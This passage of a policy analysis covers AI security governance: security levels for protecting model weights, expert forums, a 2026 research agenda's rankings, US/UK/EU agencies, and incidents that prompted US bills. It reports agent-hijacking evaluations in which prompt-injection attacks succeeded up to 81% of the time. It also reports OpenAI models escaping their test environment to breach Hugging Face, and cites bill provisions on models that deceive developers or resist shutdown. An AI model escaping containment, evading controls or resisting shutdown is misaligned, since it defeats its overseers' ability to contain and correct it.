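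The researchers found 44 ways to steal this knowledge and defined five more levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for protecting it. Their experts thought even weak attackers could exploit people, such as an employee who says too much at a conference. Technical controls can't stop that, so the main defence is to divide up information and let few people know the whole of anything. ISL1 and ISL2 consist of ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds measures such as a formal system for classifying data and a programme to detect disloyal staff. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company might need isolated buildings that block electronic signals, government-standard vetting, and limits on where its researchers travel and whom they talk to.

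Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level would require but let companies decide which ideas deserve it. This makes the scale easier to accept, since no company has to admit that it is failing. But a company that ignores other people's losses from a theft will tend to choose too low a level, and the framework does not correct this. The report was still forthcoming when the *AI Security Priorities* agenda cited it in July 2026, so companies have had little time to respond.

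### Forums

The AI Security Forum, a series of one-day meetings, spread these ideas among specialists and officials. *Consider attending the AI Security Forum '24* described the event as a continuation of the 2023 X-infosec Forum. The organisers saw a significant chance that AI would transform the world within ten years and doubted that anyone was on track to secure it by then. They wanted to establish what specialists knew, recruit people into the field and start collaborations.

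| Date | Place | Approximate size | Who or what was on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Las Vegas | 180 | Security chief of Anthropic; RAND's findings on weights |
| February 2025 | Paris | 200 | Yoshua Bengio on EU rules; the UK AI Security Institute |
| July 2025 | Washington | 150 | Two members of Congress; workshops on hardware, weights and partnerships with government |
| August 2025 | Las Vegas | 200 | Anthropic's path to ASL-3; AI agents as insider threats |

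The AI Security Forum held its Las Vegas meetings alongside DEF CON, a large hacker conference, where it could find security experts who had never worked on AI. Its Paris meeting came just before an international AI summit. In a short talk there, Austin Carson of the nonprofit SeedAI tried to explain why AI security legislation moved so slowly in Washington, according to *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025). Five months later the organisers held a forum in Washington, and its programme listed Representatives Bill Foster and Don Beyer, a Senate policy adviser and a fellow from the House committee on China. Companies and government departments also sent people. The Forum scheduled another Washington meeting for June 2026.

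Much of the discussion at AI Security Forum's Vegas event in August 2025 was about using AI for hacking and defense rather than about protecting AI itself. The *Vegas Forum Schedule* lists 19 sessions in four tracks: six on securing AI infrastructure, six on AI for defensive security, five on offensive security, and two on hardware for verifying what AI systems do. The tracks overlapped, since one talk under defensive security was about using AI to protect model weights.

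The forums could do little to raise public attention because attendance was by invitation or application and some speakers allowed no recording. Anthropic's security chief discussed the challenges of reaching ASL-3 in a talk held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets listeners use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule probably made him franker with his colleagues, but it also meant that reporters could not write about the talk.

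The organisers could reasonably claim some success with specialists. In their 2025 schedule, they describe RAND's report on model weights as an influence on several speakers' work. The description appears in a notice for a talk by one of the report's co-authors, but the programme fits it. Nobody has published figures on how many people changed jobs or started projects because of a forum.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit that helped to run the Paris forum, also holds broader meetings. Its Washington conference in March 2026 drew more than 200 policymakers, researchers and technologists, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026). RAND was a partner, and the programme covered other subjects besides protecting AI systems. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy (TIAP) Conference 2026* mentions sessions on child safety and on whether federal law should override state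 law. A smaller event, which FAR.AI describes in *AViD Workshop 2026*, was more closely related to AI security. Participants discussed how outsiders could check AI systems without full access to the weights, which matters because every inspector with full access is another person who might leak them.

The same people turn up repeatedly. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav both worked on RAND's weights report, spoke in Las Vegas, Paris and Washington, and co-wrote the 2026 agenda. At least six of its 12 authors appear on the forum's programmes or in AI Security Forum's *AI Sec Forum People*. A small group can agree on terms quickly and trust one another with sensitive information. But a legislator who reads three reports and hears two talks may think that five groups reached the same conclusion independently, when many of the same people were behind all of them.

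### The 2026 agenda

By 2026 the field had far more proposals than people to carry them out. Gekker and colleagues tried to put the proposals in order. They invited 30 senior experts to interviews, and five accepted: a US official, a British official, one person from industry and two from nonprofits. The interviews helped produce a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added their own ideas, and after the researchers merged duplicates, they rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The final list had 68 projects.

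Seven more experts, out of about 20 invited, estimated how much effort each project would take. Two researchers also searched for serious attempts already under way. The team combined these figures into a second score:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. If three groups are already working on a problem, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value under the formula. "Effort" covers difficulty and the need for coordination as well as money.

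A national deterrence strategy ranked first in importance. Under it, the US government would decide in advance how to respond, perhaps with sanctions, if another state stole model weights or sabotaged an AI company. It would keep the details secret and publish a shorter, vaguer warning. Gekker and colleagues argue that foreign governments may now expect no consequences, because private companies own the models and the US government has never said what it would do. American agencies can usually work out who was behind a major cyberattack, but proving it in public is harder, so the strategy would have to cover cases where the accused government denies responsibility.

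A resource hub came first for cost-effectiveness. It would be a free online collection of guidance, tools and training material on AI security. The table compares these two projects with four others. The last column divides the importance score by the cost-effectiveness score to give a rough value for effort multiplied by the number of groups at work, including the new one.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × groups |
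|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | 260 |
| Government intelligence for AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 | 330 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | 2,000 |
| Protocols for auditing AI security | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
| Specifications for top-tier red teams | 18.00 | 1.27 | 14 |
| Resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | 4 |

The workshop rated deterrence more than five times as important as the hub, but the formula divides deterrence's score by a number almost 70 times as large as the hub's. A few capable people could build the hub, which is a website, while a deterrence strategy needs agreement among the White House, the intelligence agencies and at least four departments, and no office is in charge of getting it. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data and weights while a computer processes them, scores even lower because it requires years of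 engineering. Auditing protocols are the best compromise, with high scores on both measures.

The lists therefore suit different readers. A nonprofit with three employees could start on the hub soon, while only senior officials could finish the deterrence strategy, though outsiders can help with it. Gekker and colleagues suggest that think tanks work out which responses would be proportionate to which attacks, and which responses would need new laws.

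The exact order means much less than the decimals suggest. Before averaging, the team converted the ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match how the scoring guide described each one. This makes sense if the best projects are ten times as valuable as the good ones, a difference that an ordinary average would hide. But it also gives every 5 enormous weight in a small group.

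With only five possible ratings and at most 14 people voting, the published averages and standard deviations are enough to reconstruct some of the votes. Of the nine people who rated the deterrence strategy, four gave it a 5, two a 4, two a 3 and one a 2. If one of the four had chosen 4 instead, the strategy's score would have dropped to 36.89, putting it seventh. Sharing government intelligence with AI companies finished only 0.14 points behind the deterrence strategy and had broader support, since 11 of the 12 people who rated it gave it a 4 or a 5.

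The hub's position is even weaker. Only one of the twelve people who rated it gave it a 5, and that vote supplied 100 of its 105 points. If that person had chosen 4, the hub's cost-effectiveness would have fallen from 2.29 to about 0.33, and it would have dropped out of the top ten.

Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on small groups recruited through professional networks, that their conversion may amplify extreme ratings, and that they could count only the efforts they could find. Secret government work on deterrence would be hard to find, so the deterrence project may be less neglected than its score indicates. The agenda is more useful as a list of worthwhile projects than as a ranking. The hub may still be a good idea because it would cost so little to try.

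Commercial interests are a further reason for caution. Lahav and two of his co-authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI companies and governments. Lahav and one of those co-authors, Omer Nevo, founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. The paper discloses all this, including that both companies could gain if people follow its advice.

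RAND sent the paper to reviewers who had no financial stake in the outcome. It gave them the full disclosure before they started and asked whether the method could have favoured the companies and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Such a review can catch a biased question or an exaggerated claim, but it can't show how a different 14 people would have voted.

A deterrence strategy and a free website would bring Irregular little business, so the results don't look like purely a sales pitch. But the next two projects by cost-effectiveness score, auditing protocols and red-team specifications, are close to what the company sells. Experts with nothing to sell might well agree that AI companies need better audits, since people outside the industry have wanted them for years. Another group could test this by asking a larger panel with no security vendors to score the same 68 projects.

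## Government agencies responsible for AI security

Governments could order AI companies to protect their models, whereas research institutes can only advise them. But most government agencies that work on AI security can't issue such orders. Agencies in the United States and Britain mainly offer developers voluntary guidance and testing. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to protect them, though its cybersecurity agency doesn't enforce the requirement.

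| Body | Its job | Main work on protecting AI systems | Who must obey it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), US | Technical standards and measurement | Classification of attacks on AI; draft security controls | Federal agencies, for its general security controls; no private developer |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside NIST | Testing AI models; guidelines on their security | Model evaluations; research on hijacked agents | Nobody |
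| CISA, US | Defending civilian government networks; advising essential services | Joint guidance; a voluntary process for sharing incidents | Civilian federal agencies, when it issues a binding directive |
| AI Security Center, inside the US National Security Agency (NSA) | Protecting AI in defence and national security | Guidance on deploying AI and protecting its data | No private developer |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), UK | Technical authority on cyber security, including AI | International guidelines for building secure AI | Nobody |
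| AI Security Institute, UK | Research on the risks of advanced AI | Tests of models and their safeguards | Nobody |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Advice and support for EU countries | Threat reports; a framework of good practice | Nobody |
| AI Office, inside the European Commission | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Supervising the duty to protect the most capable ones | Developers that offer those models in the EU |

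### American agencies

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. Its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts them by the attacker's goal, the stage of the model's life when the attack happens, and what the attacker knows and controls. For example, data poisoning happens before the model is finished and requires control of only part of the training data, while prompt injection happens after release and requires only the ability to write text that the model will read. A security team can use these distinctions to work out which attackers could reach its own system.

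A taxonomy of attacks doesn't explain how to respond to them, so NIST is also writing control overlays, each of which adapts its large catalogue of general security measures to one technology. Federal agencies must apply this catalogue, SP 800-53, to their own systems. It includes measures that limit who can read sensitive files, for instance, and an overlay could explain how to apply them to model weights. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAIS)* describes five planned overlays, covering generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

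NIST aimed to release a public draft of the first overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In October 2026, the latest draft on its project page was still an annotated outline from January. That outline covers predictive AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. The overlay for AI developers, which would be more useful to frontier developers, had not appeared. Even once an overlay was finished, private companies could use "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as they liked.

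NIST has tried to clear up the confusion between attacks on AI and attacks that use it. Its draft Cyber AI Profile, published in December 2025, treats securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting AI-enabled attacks as separate tasks. Mondaq's *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity, solicits public comment* reports that NIST also asked the public how to measure and improve the security of AI agents.

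CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, began as the US AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced its new name and duties in June 2025. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre would help develop guidelines to measure and improve the security of AI systems and would look for backdoors in foreign AI. Its tests for national security risks, however, would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, which mostly concern the use of AI to carry out attacks rather than attacks on AI systems.

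The centre's staff had already studied prompt injection under the old name. Their technical post from January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, describes attacks on an agent built on one of Anthropic's models. The strongest attack in an existing public test worked 11% of the time. Staff and their British counterparts then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time. Making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. A company that tries each known attack only once could therefore think its agent is much safer than it is.

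Developers let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models under voluntary agreements, sometimes before release. NIST reported in 2026 that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the government nor the companies have to act on the results. The centre was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although it seems to have tested the technology days earlier.

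The centre also lost some of its independence in 2026. In April, the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible. Published test results from a government body could have helped careful developers stand out.

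CISA has more legal power than NIST over other parts of government. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and could presumably use one to make them fix or remove an insecure AI tool. It can't use one to make a company like OpenAI protect its model weights, but it publishes advice for companies, usually with partners. In May 2025 it joined the NSA and others in issuing guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. That December it issued joint principles for adding AI to the equipment that runs factories and utilities.

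The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023 to protect AI used in defence and national security and to advise the companies that supply it. The centre's main guide, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), advises organisations to guard against theft by isolating the storage of model weights and using hardware protections where feasible. The guide is for organisations that run AI built by someone else, so a developer training a new model would need other guidance for much of its security plan.

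The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, so it may know which states are trying to steal models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models have cyber abilities advanced enough for special treatment. That decision is based on what a model can do to other computers, so a model could receive the designation even if its developer protects its weights badly.

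### British and European agencies

In November 2023, Britain's NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with CISA. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines, which cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems and recommend that developers consider likely attackers from the start. They were voluntary, and general enough for countries with very different laws to endorse.

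The British government turned similar advice into a voluntary code of practice on 31 January 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *Government publishes new AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide* (2025) explains that officials wanted a separate code because AI has weaknesses that ordinary software lacks, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. They also wanted to set out the minimum that companies throughout the AI supply chain should do.

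Within a year, the standards body ETSI had based a European standard, EN 304 223, on the code. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to both the code and the 2023 guidelines. ETSI (2026) describes the standard as baseline requirements covering an AI system's whole life.

The standard still isn't law. In the EU, a company that follows a standard officially linked to a law can usually presume that it complies with the law's matching requirements. Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists no linked directive or regulation for EN 304 223 in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). Following the standard may make a company more secure, but it creates no such presumption under the AI Act. Buyers could still give the standard some force, for example if a hospital refused to buy from a supplier that doesn't meet it.

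In December 2025 the NCSC warned that developers might never fully eliminate prompt injection, because language models don't reliably separate instructions from the data they read. It advised organisations to limit the damage a hijacked system can do. For example, an assistant that can read invoices but not send them can do less damage if an attacker hijacks it.

Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers, but it does research and tests models, and its tests of safeguards directly help protect AI systems. Transformer found that OpenAI's published document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by its American counterpart, CAISI. This comparison may be unfair to CAISI, since companies choose what to disclose and some of its findings may be secret. Still, the British findings show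 that an agency without legal powers can help developers who give it access.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises on AI security but has no authority over AI developers. Its 2023 framework for AI has three layers: ordinary cybersecurity, measures specific to AI, and measures for particular industries such as energy or health. An energy company would start with passwords and software updates, then protect its models and training data, then consider what a manipulated forecast could do to the power grid.

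The binding duties come from the EU's AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour, and lists data poisoning among the attacks to address. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, including this requirement. It will apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval. National authorities will do most of the enforcement.

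Article 55 is more relevant to stolen weights. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article doesn't define "adequate", so the AI Office has to judge what level of attacker the developer should be able to stop.

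### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

Two of these bodies changed their names in 2025. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference. In the United States, officials first planned to rename their institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). A few days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it.

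The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explained the AI Security Institute's name with examples of AI-enabled harm (chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse) rather than the protection of AI systems, which the name might suggest. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team.

The AI Security Institute's remit already included protecting AI when it was called the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), put both safety and security in scope and set out four areas for testing. The table compares these areas with the examples of current research on the institute's website.

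| Area in the 2023 programme | What it covered | Closest current areas |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Help with cybercrime, weapons and disinformation | Cyber misuse |
| Societal impacts | Bias, discrimination, psychological harm, effects on democracy | Human influence; societal resilience |
| System safety and security | Broken safeguards; insecure model weights | Safeguards |
| Loss of control | Models that deceive people, copy themselves or resist correction | Alignment; control; autonomy |

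The current list doesn't mention model weights, which the 2023 programme did, but the list is not complete and researchers may still be working on the subject. There is little public sign that the renaming increased the institute's work on protecting AI systems.

Critics thought the government institute was narrowing its purpose. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was among the experts who worried about the change in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) made a different criticism, arguing that the government institute would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator and neglect AI that malfunctions by itself. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether it is safe.

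The critics were right about bias, which the government explicitly dropped. Kyle (2025) told the chair of Parliament's science committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, but a later prime minister abolished that department. The critics' fear about malfunctioning AI has proved less accurate. In the same letter, sent ten days after the announcement, Kyle wrote that the country couldn't ignore risks from the models themselves. The institute still studies whether AI systems behave as intended and whether people can control them.

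The American institute's stated purpose changed more. Its 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). NIST summarised the strategy's principles as the belief that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The 2025 mandate limits national security testing to "demonstrable risks", adds assessments of foreign AI, and directs the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. It no longer includes individual rights, and the security of AI systems is now the first duty it lists.

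A more favourable reading is that the new names kept existing work politically acceptable. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, said it had focused on security from the start, and Kyle insisted that its work wouldn't change. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, relayed the view that the American institute's core mission had continued under a new name because both parties supported it. Lutnick attacked "censorship and regulations" when he announced the change, so an office with "safety" in its name might have struggled to keep his support.

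Most of the evidence fits Anthony Downs's expectation that agencies created at a peak of public interest will outlast it. Both institutes survived changes of government and went on testing models. Changing their names may be one way agencies survive, but the American centre still lost its director and its freedom to publish a year after it was renamed.

NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the consortium that advises it on AI, which had included more than 280 organisations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists the consortium's six new task groups, none of which deals only with protecting AI systems. A group whose title begins with "Bias Effects" covers vulnerabilities and leaks of sensitive information. That title suggests that NIST did not remove every subject the administration disliked.

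On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", a change aimed at improving public opinion of the technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. CAISI became CAISSI, but its duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The overlays project still covers the same subject, although its title no longer includes the word "Securing". Anyone who counts mentions of "AI security" in federal documents will now also have to search for "SI security" to avoid recording a false drop in attention.

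### Who would answer for a stolen model

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an American company's best model, the FBI would investigate the crime. The NSA might learn from intercepted messages who was responsible, and CISA could help the company remove the intruders if it asked. CAISI could estimate what the thieves could do with the model. The company would have to explain the theft to its investors, but none of these four agencies has a legal duty to make sure beforehand that the company protects its weights.

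Trump's June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register, makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. It assigns specific officials to find software flaws, defend government networks and prosecute criminals who use AI, but it assigns no one to check how well developers guard their models.

The response to Mythos suggests who might take charge in a crisis. Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who initially weighed in, including the treasury and commerce secretaries and the national cyber director. The head of CAISI held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Mythos raised the question of what a model could do in the wrong hands, and the theft of a model would make that question more urgent. Without a lead agency, the decision about how to respond would probably again depend on who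 had the president's attention.

Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose mission of promoting growth can conflict with strict security. The options include the Department of Energy, which has national security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. The NSA knows more about foreign spies, but an intelligence agency often has reasons to keep a theft secret, which would make it hard for the public to judge how well the agency was doing.

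A single lead agency would need expertise in counter-espionage, policing and engineering to protect model weights, and no existing body is strong in all three. If it had responsibility but no power to inspect companies, it would also be blamed for decisions it couldn't influence. It would need at least the right to see a developer's defences and demand improvements, powers that current US policy avoids granting.

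Britain divided the responsibility further in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and broke up the science and technology department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. Cyber security policy went to the culture and media department, while the NCSC stayed within GCHQ. A theft from Google DeepMind in London could therefore involve all three parts of government, as well as the police.

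In SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic asked whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated under this arrangement. She also saw an advantage, because the Cabinet Office gives the institute more direct influence over other departments. Another executive, Yogesh Agarwal of RightCue, warned that businesses might not know which department to deal with. Both work for companies with an interest in clear rules, but their concern is reasonable because protecting a model draws on both AI and cybersecurity.

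The EU comes closest to having an agency answerable for AI security. After a theft, the AI Office could ask whether the developer's protection had been adequate and fine the developer if it had not, and critics could ask the office what it had checked beforehand. But the office would first have to learn of the theft. National governments remain responsible for counter-espionage, and most frontier developers keep their staff and main data centres in the United States, where EU officials would need the company's cooperation to inspect anything.

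## How incidents became hearings, orders and bills

No US agency has the job of checking how well AI developers guard their models. The federal government had several chances to create one after incidents in 2025 and 2026. Officials responded with an executive order, hearings and more than a dozen bills, but most of these aimed to stop hackers from using AI or to stop AI systems from acting on their own. When legislators took up attacks on AI systems, they were often thinking of Chinese companies. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026.

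### Complaints about Chinese copying

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy abilities from OpenAI's models. Until then distillation had mostly interested specialists, but legislators could easily understand a complaint about a Chinese competitor.

By spring 2026 the complaint had led to a House bill that aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the key technical features of closed American models. According to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 22 April, a week after the bill was introduced.

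In August, Republican senator Bill Hagerty introduced the BLADE Act with another Republican and two Democrats. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) explains that the White House had complained weeks earlier about Chinese developers training their models on American ones. Under the bill, the government would identify and publicly name the foreign organisations behind large distillation campaigns. The Commerce Department would then impose export controls on them, and the Treasury would impose financial sanctions.

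Such penalties would hurt a company that needs American technology or customers, but would matter less to one that already does without them. Investigators would also have to find out who was behind the accounts that copied the model. The main provisions place no requirements on American developers, which probably made the bill easier for both parties to support.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure from both parties for tighter chip export controls in the annual defence bill. It also describes legislators circulating possible wording from four bills, including the BLADE Act.

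John Kingdon's account of policy windows fits this well, because the senators had a finished proposal when an opportunity appeared. But Congress could easily drop the measure against distillation. The House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions, and they could add them without the distillation measure.

### Mythos, the executive order and the June hearing

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos in April 2026 because of what hackers might do with the model. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on models with advanced cyber abilities. Thomas Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event includes events that reveal the possibility of greater harm in future, so the announcement of Mythos could qualify even if the model had not yet hurt anyone. A warning from a leading company may sometimes be enough to prompt government action, at least if officials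 can picture the harm.

Most of the order, as published in the Federal Register, is about protecting other computers from AI. Agencies had 30 days to prioritise defending military, national security and civilian government systems. The Treasury had the same time to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of essential services would coordinate finding software flaws and releasing patches. The attorney general was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That priority would not cover a spy who bribed an engineer to copy model weights, though this would still be a crime.

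The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for examining the most capable models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The order explicitly ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

The order calls for protecting the information the government would hold from hackers and disloyal staff. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds.

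The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security, which it describes as protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks. That description fits the order's title better than its contents. A companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, matches the description more closely than the order does. Trump issued it on 5 June, mainly to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It also directs the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI technologies. The Congressional Research Service suggests this work could include sharing information, testing defences together and giving companies technical help.

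The administration could be much more forceful when it worried about a model's abilities. In June it made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

Two days after Trump signed the order, the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection held a hearing on "the AI security landscape". *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) provides a transcript. The chair, Andy Ogles, spent most of his opening statement on AI-enabled attacks and on competition from Chinese open-weight models. He asked the audience to imagine Chinese state hackers with a model that could find unknown software flaws faster than any human team.

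Ogles mentioned attacks on AI systems more briefly. He warned that a foreign adversary could copy an American model, strip out its safeguards and release it to the world. He also described AI agents as "an entirely new attack surface" but didn't explain how companies should defend them.

His emphasis partly reflects his subcommittee's job. It oversees CISA, so he wanted to know how the agency would turn early access to models into practical help for essential services. The Foreign Affairs Committee treated the copying of models as a dispute with foreign adversaries. Baumgartner and Jones would expect this difference, since a new venue often draws attention to a different side of an issue. A committee mainly concerned with the security of AI companies might have asked Ogles's witnesses how developers protect their model weights.

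### The July breach and the bills around it

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Two days later, House members introduced two major bills on AI.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a draft they had released in June. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would mainly require companies that train frontier models to publish information about the models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside reviews. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* adds that a new under secretary of commerce for AI security could license the reviewers. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic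 risk".

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes attacks on AI. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that three of the definition's four triggers don't require any harm: unauthorised access to model weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model. A stolen model would count as an incident even if the thief had not yet used it. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a break-in counts only if it leads to harm.

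The other bill introduced that day was the AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the bill would apply only if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to shut their systems down, and they would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

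The breach at Hugging Face might not have counted under this bill, which covers incidents that happen outside structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. This mismatch suggests that Lieu and Moran had written at least part of the bill before they heard about the breach, so here too the solution may have come before the event. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) nevertheless presented the two together.

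Moran had introduced another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, four weeks before the breach became public. It deals more directly with the theft of models. The Commerce Department would decide which models were capable enough to pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of those models would have seven days to report that model weights had been stolen or accessed without authorisation, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. They would also have to report models that resist shutdown, and dangerous abilities such as helping to attack essential services. Commerce would tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

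Moran thought a separate bill on reporting might attract bipartisan support and move faster than a broad one, according to Reuters' account in PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). But LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no sponsor besides Moran and no action since the bill's referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June.

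A law like this would make known thefts harder to hide, but the seven days would start only when a developer discovers the incident. Reports would go to the Commerce Department, with protection for sensitive details, so officials could learn of a theft that the public never hears about. That might help them write better policy, but a secret report would do little to create the public pressure that Birkland and Anthony Downs describe.

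A narrower Senate bill, S. 4656, covers contractors that supply frontier models to the military. Its definition of "covered incident" includes the theft of model weights and unauthorised access to them, according to the text on govinfo, the US government's document service. The government can set conditions for its own suppliers more easily than for a whole industry, so these contractors might be a practical place to start.

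In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill that would impose a more direct duty. The bill would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and "maintain a robust security programme". Anthropic had said it couldn't commit to the strictest measures alone, so it has a reason to want rules that bind its competitors too. A company that helps write such rules can also shape them to suit itself. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

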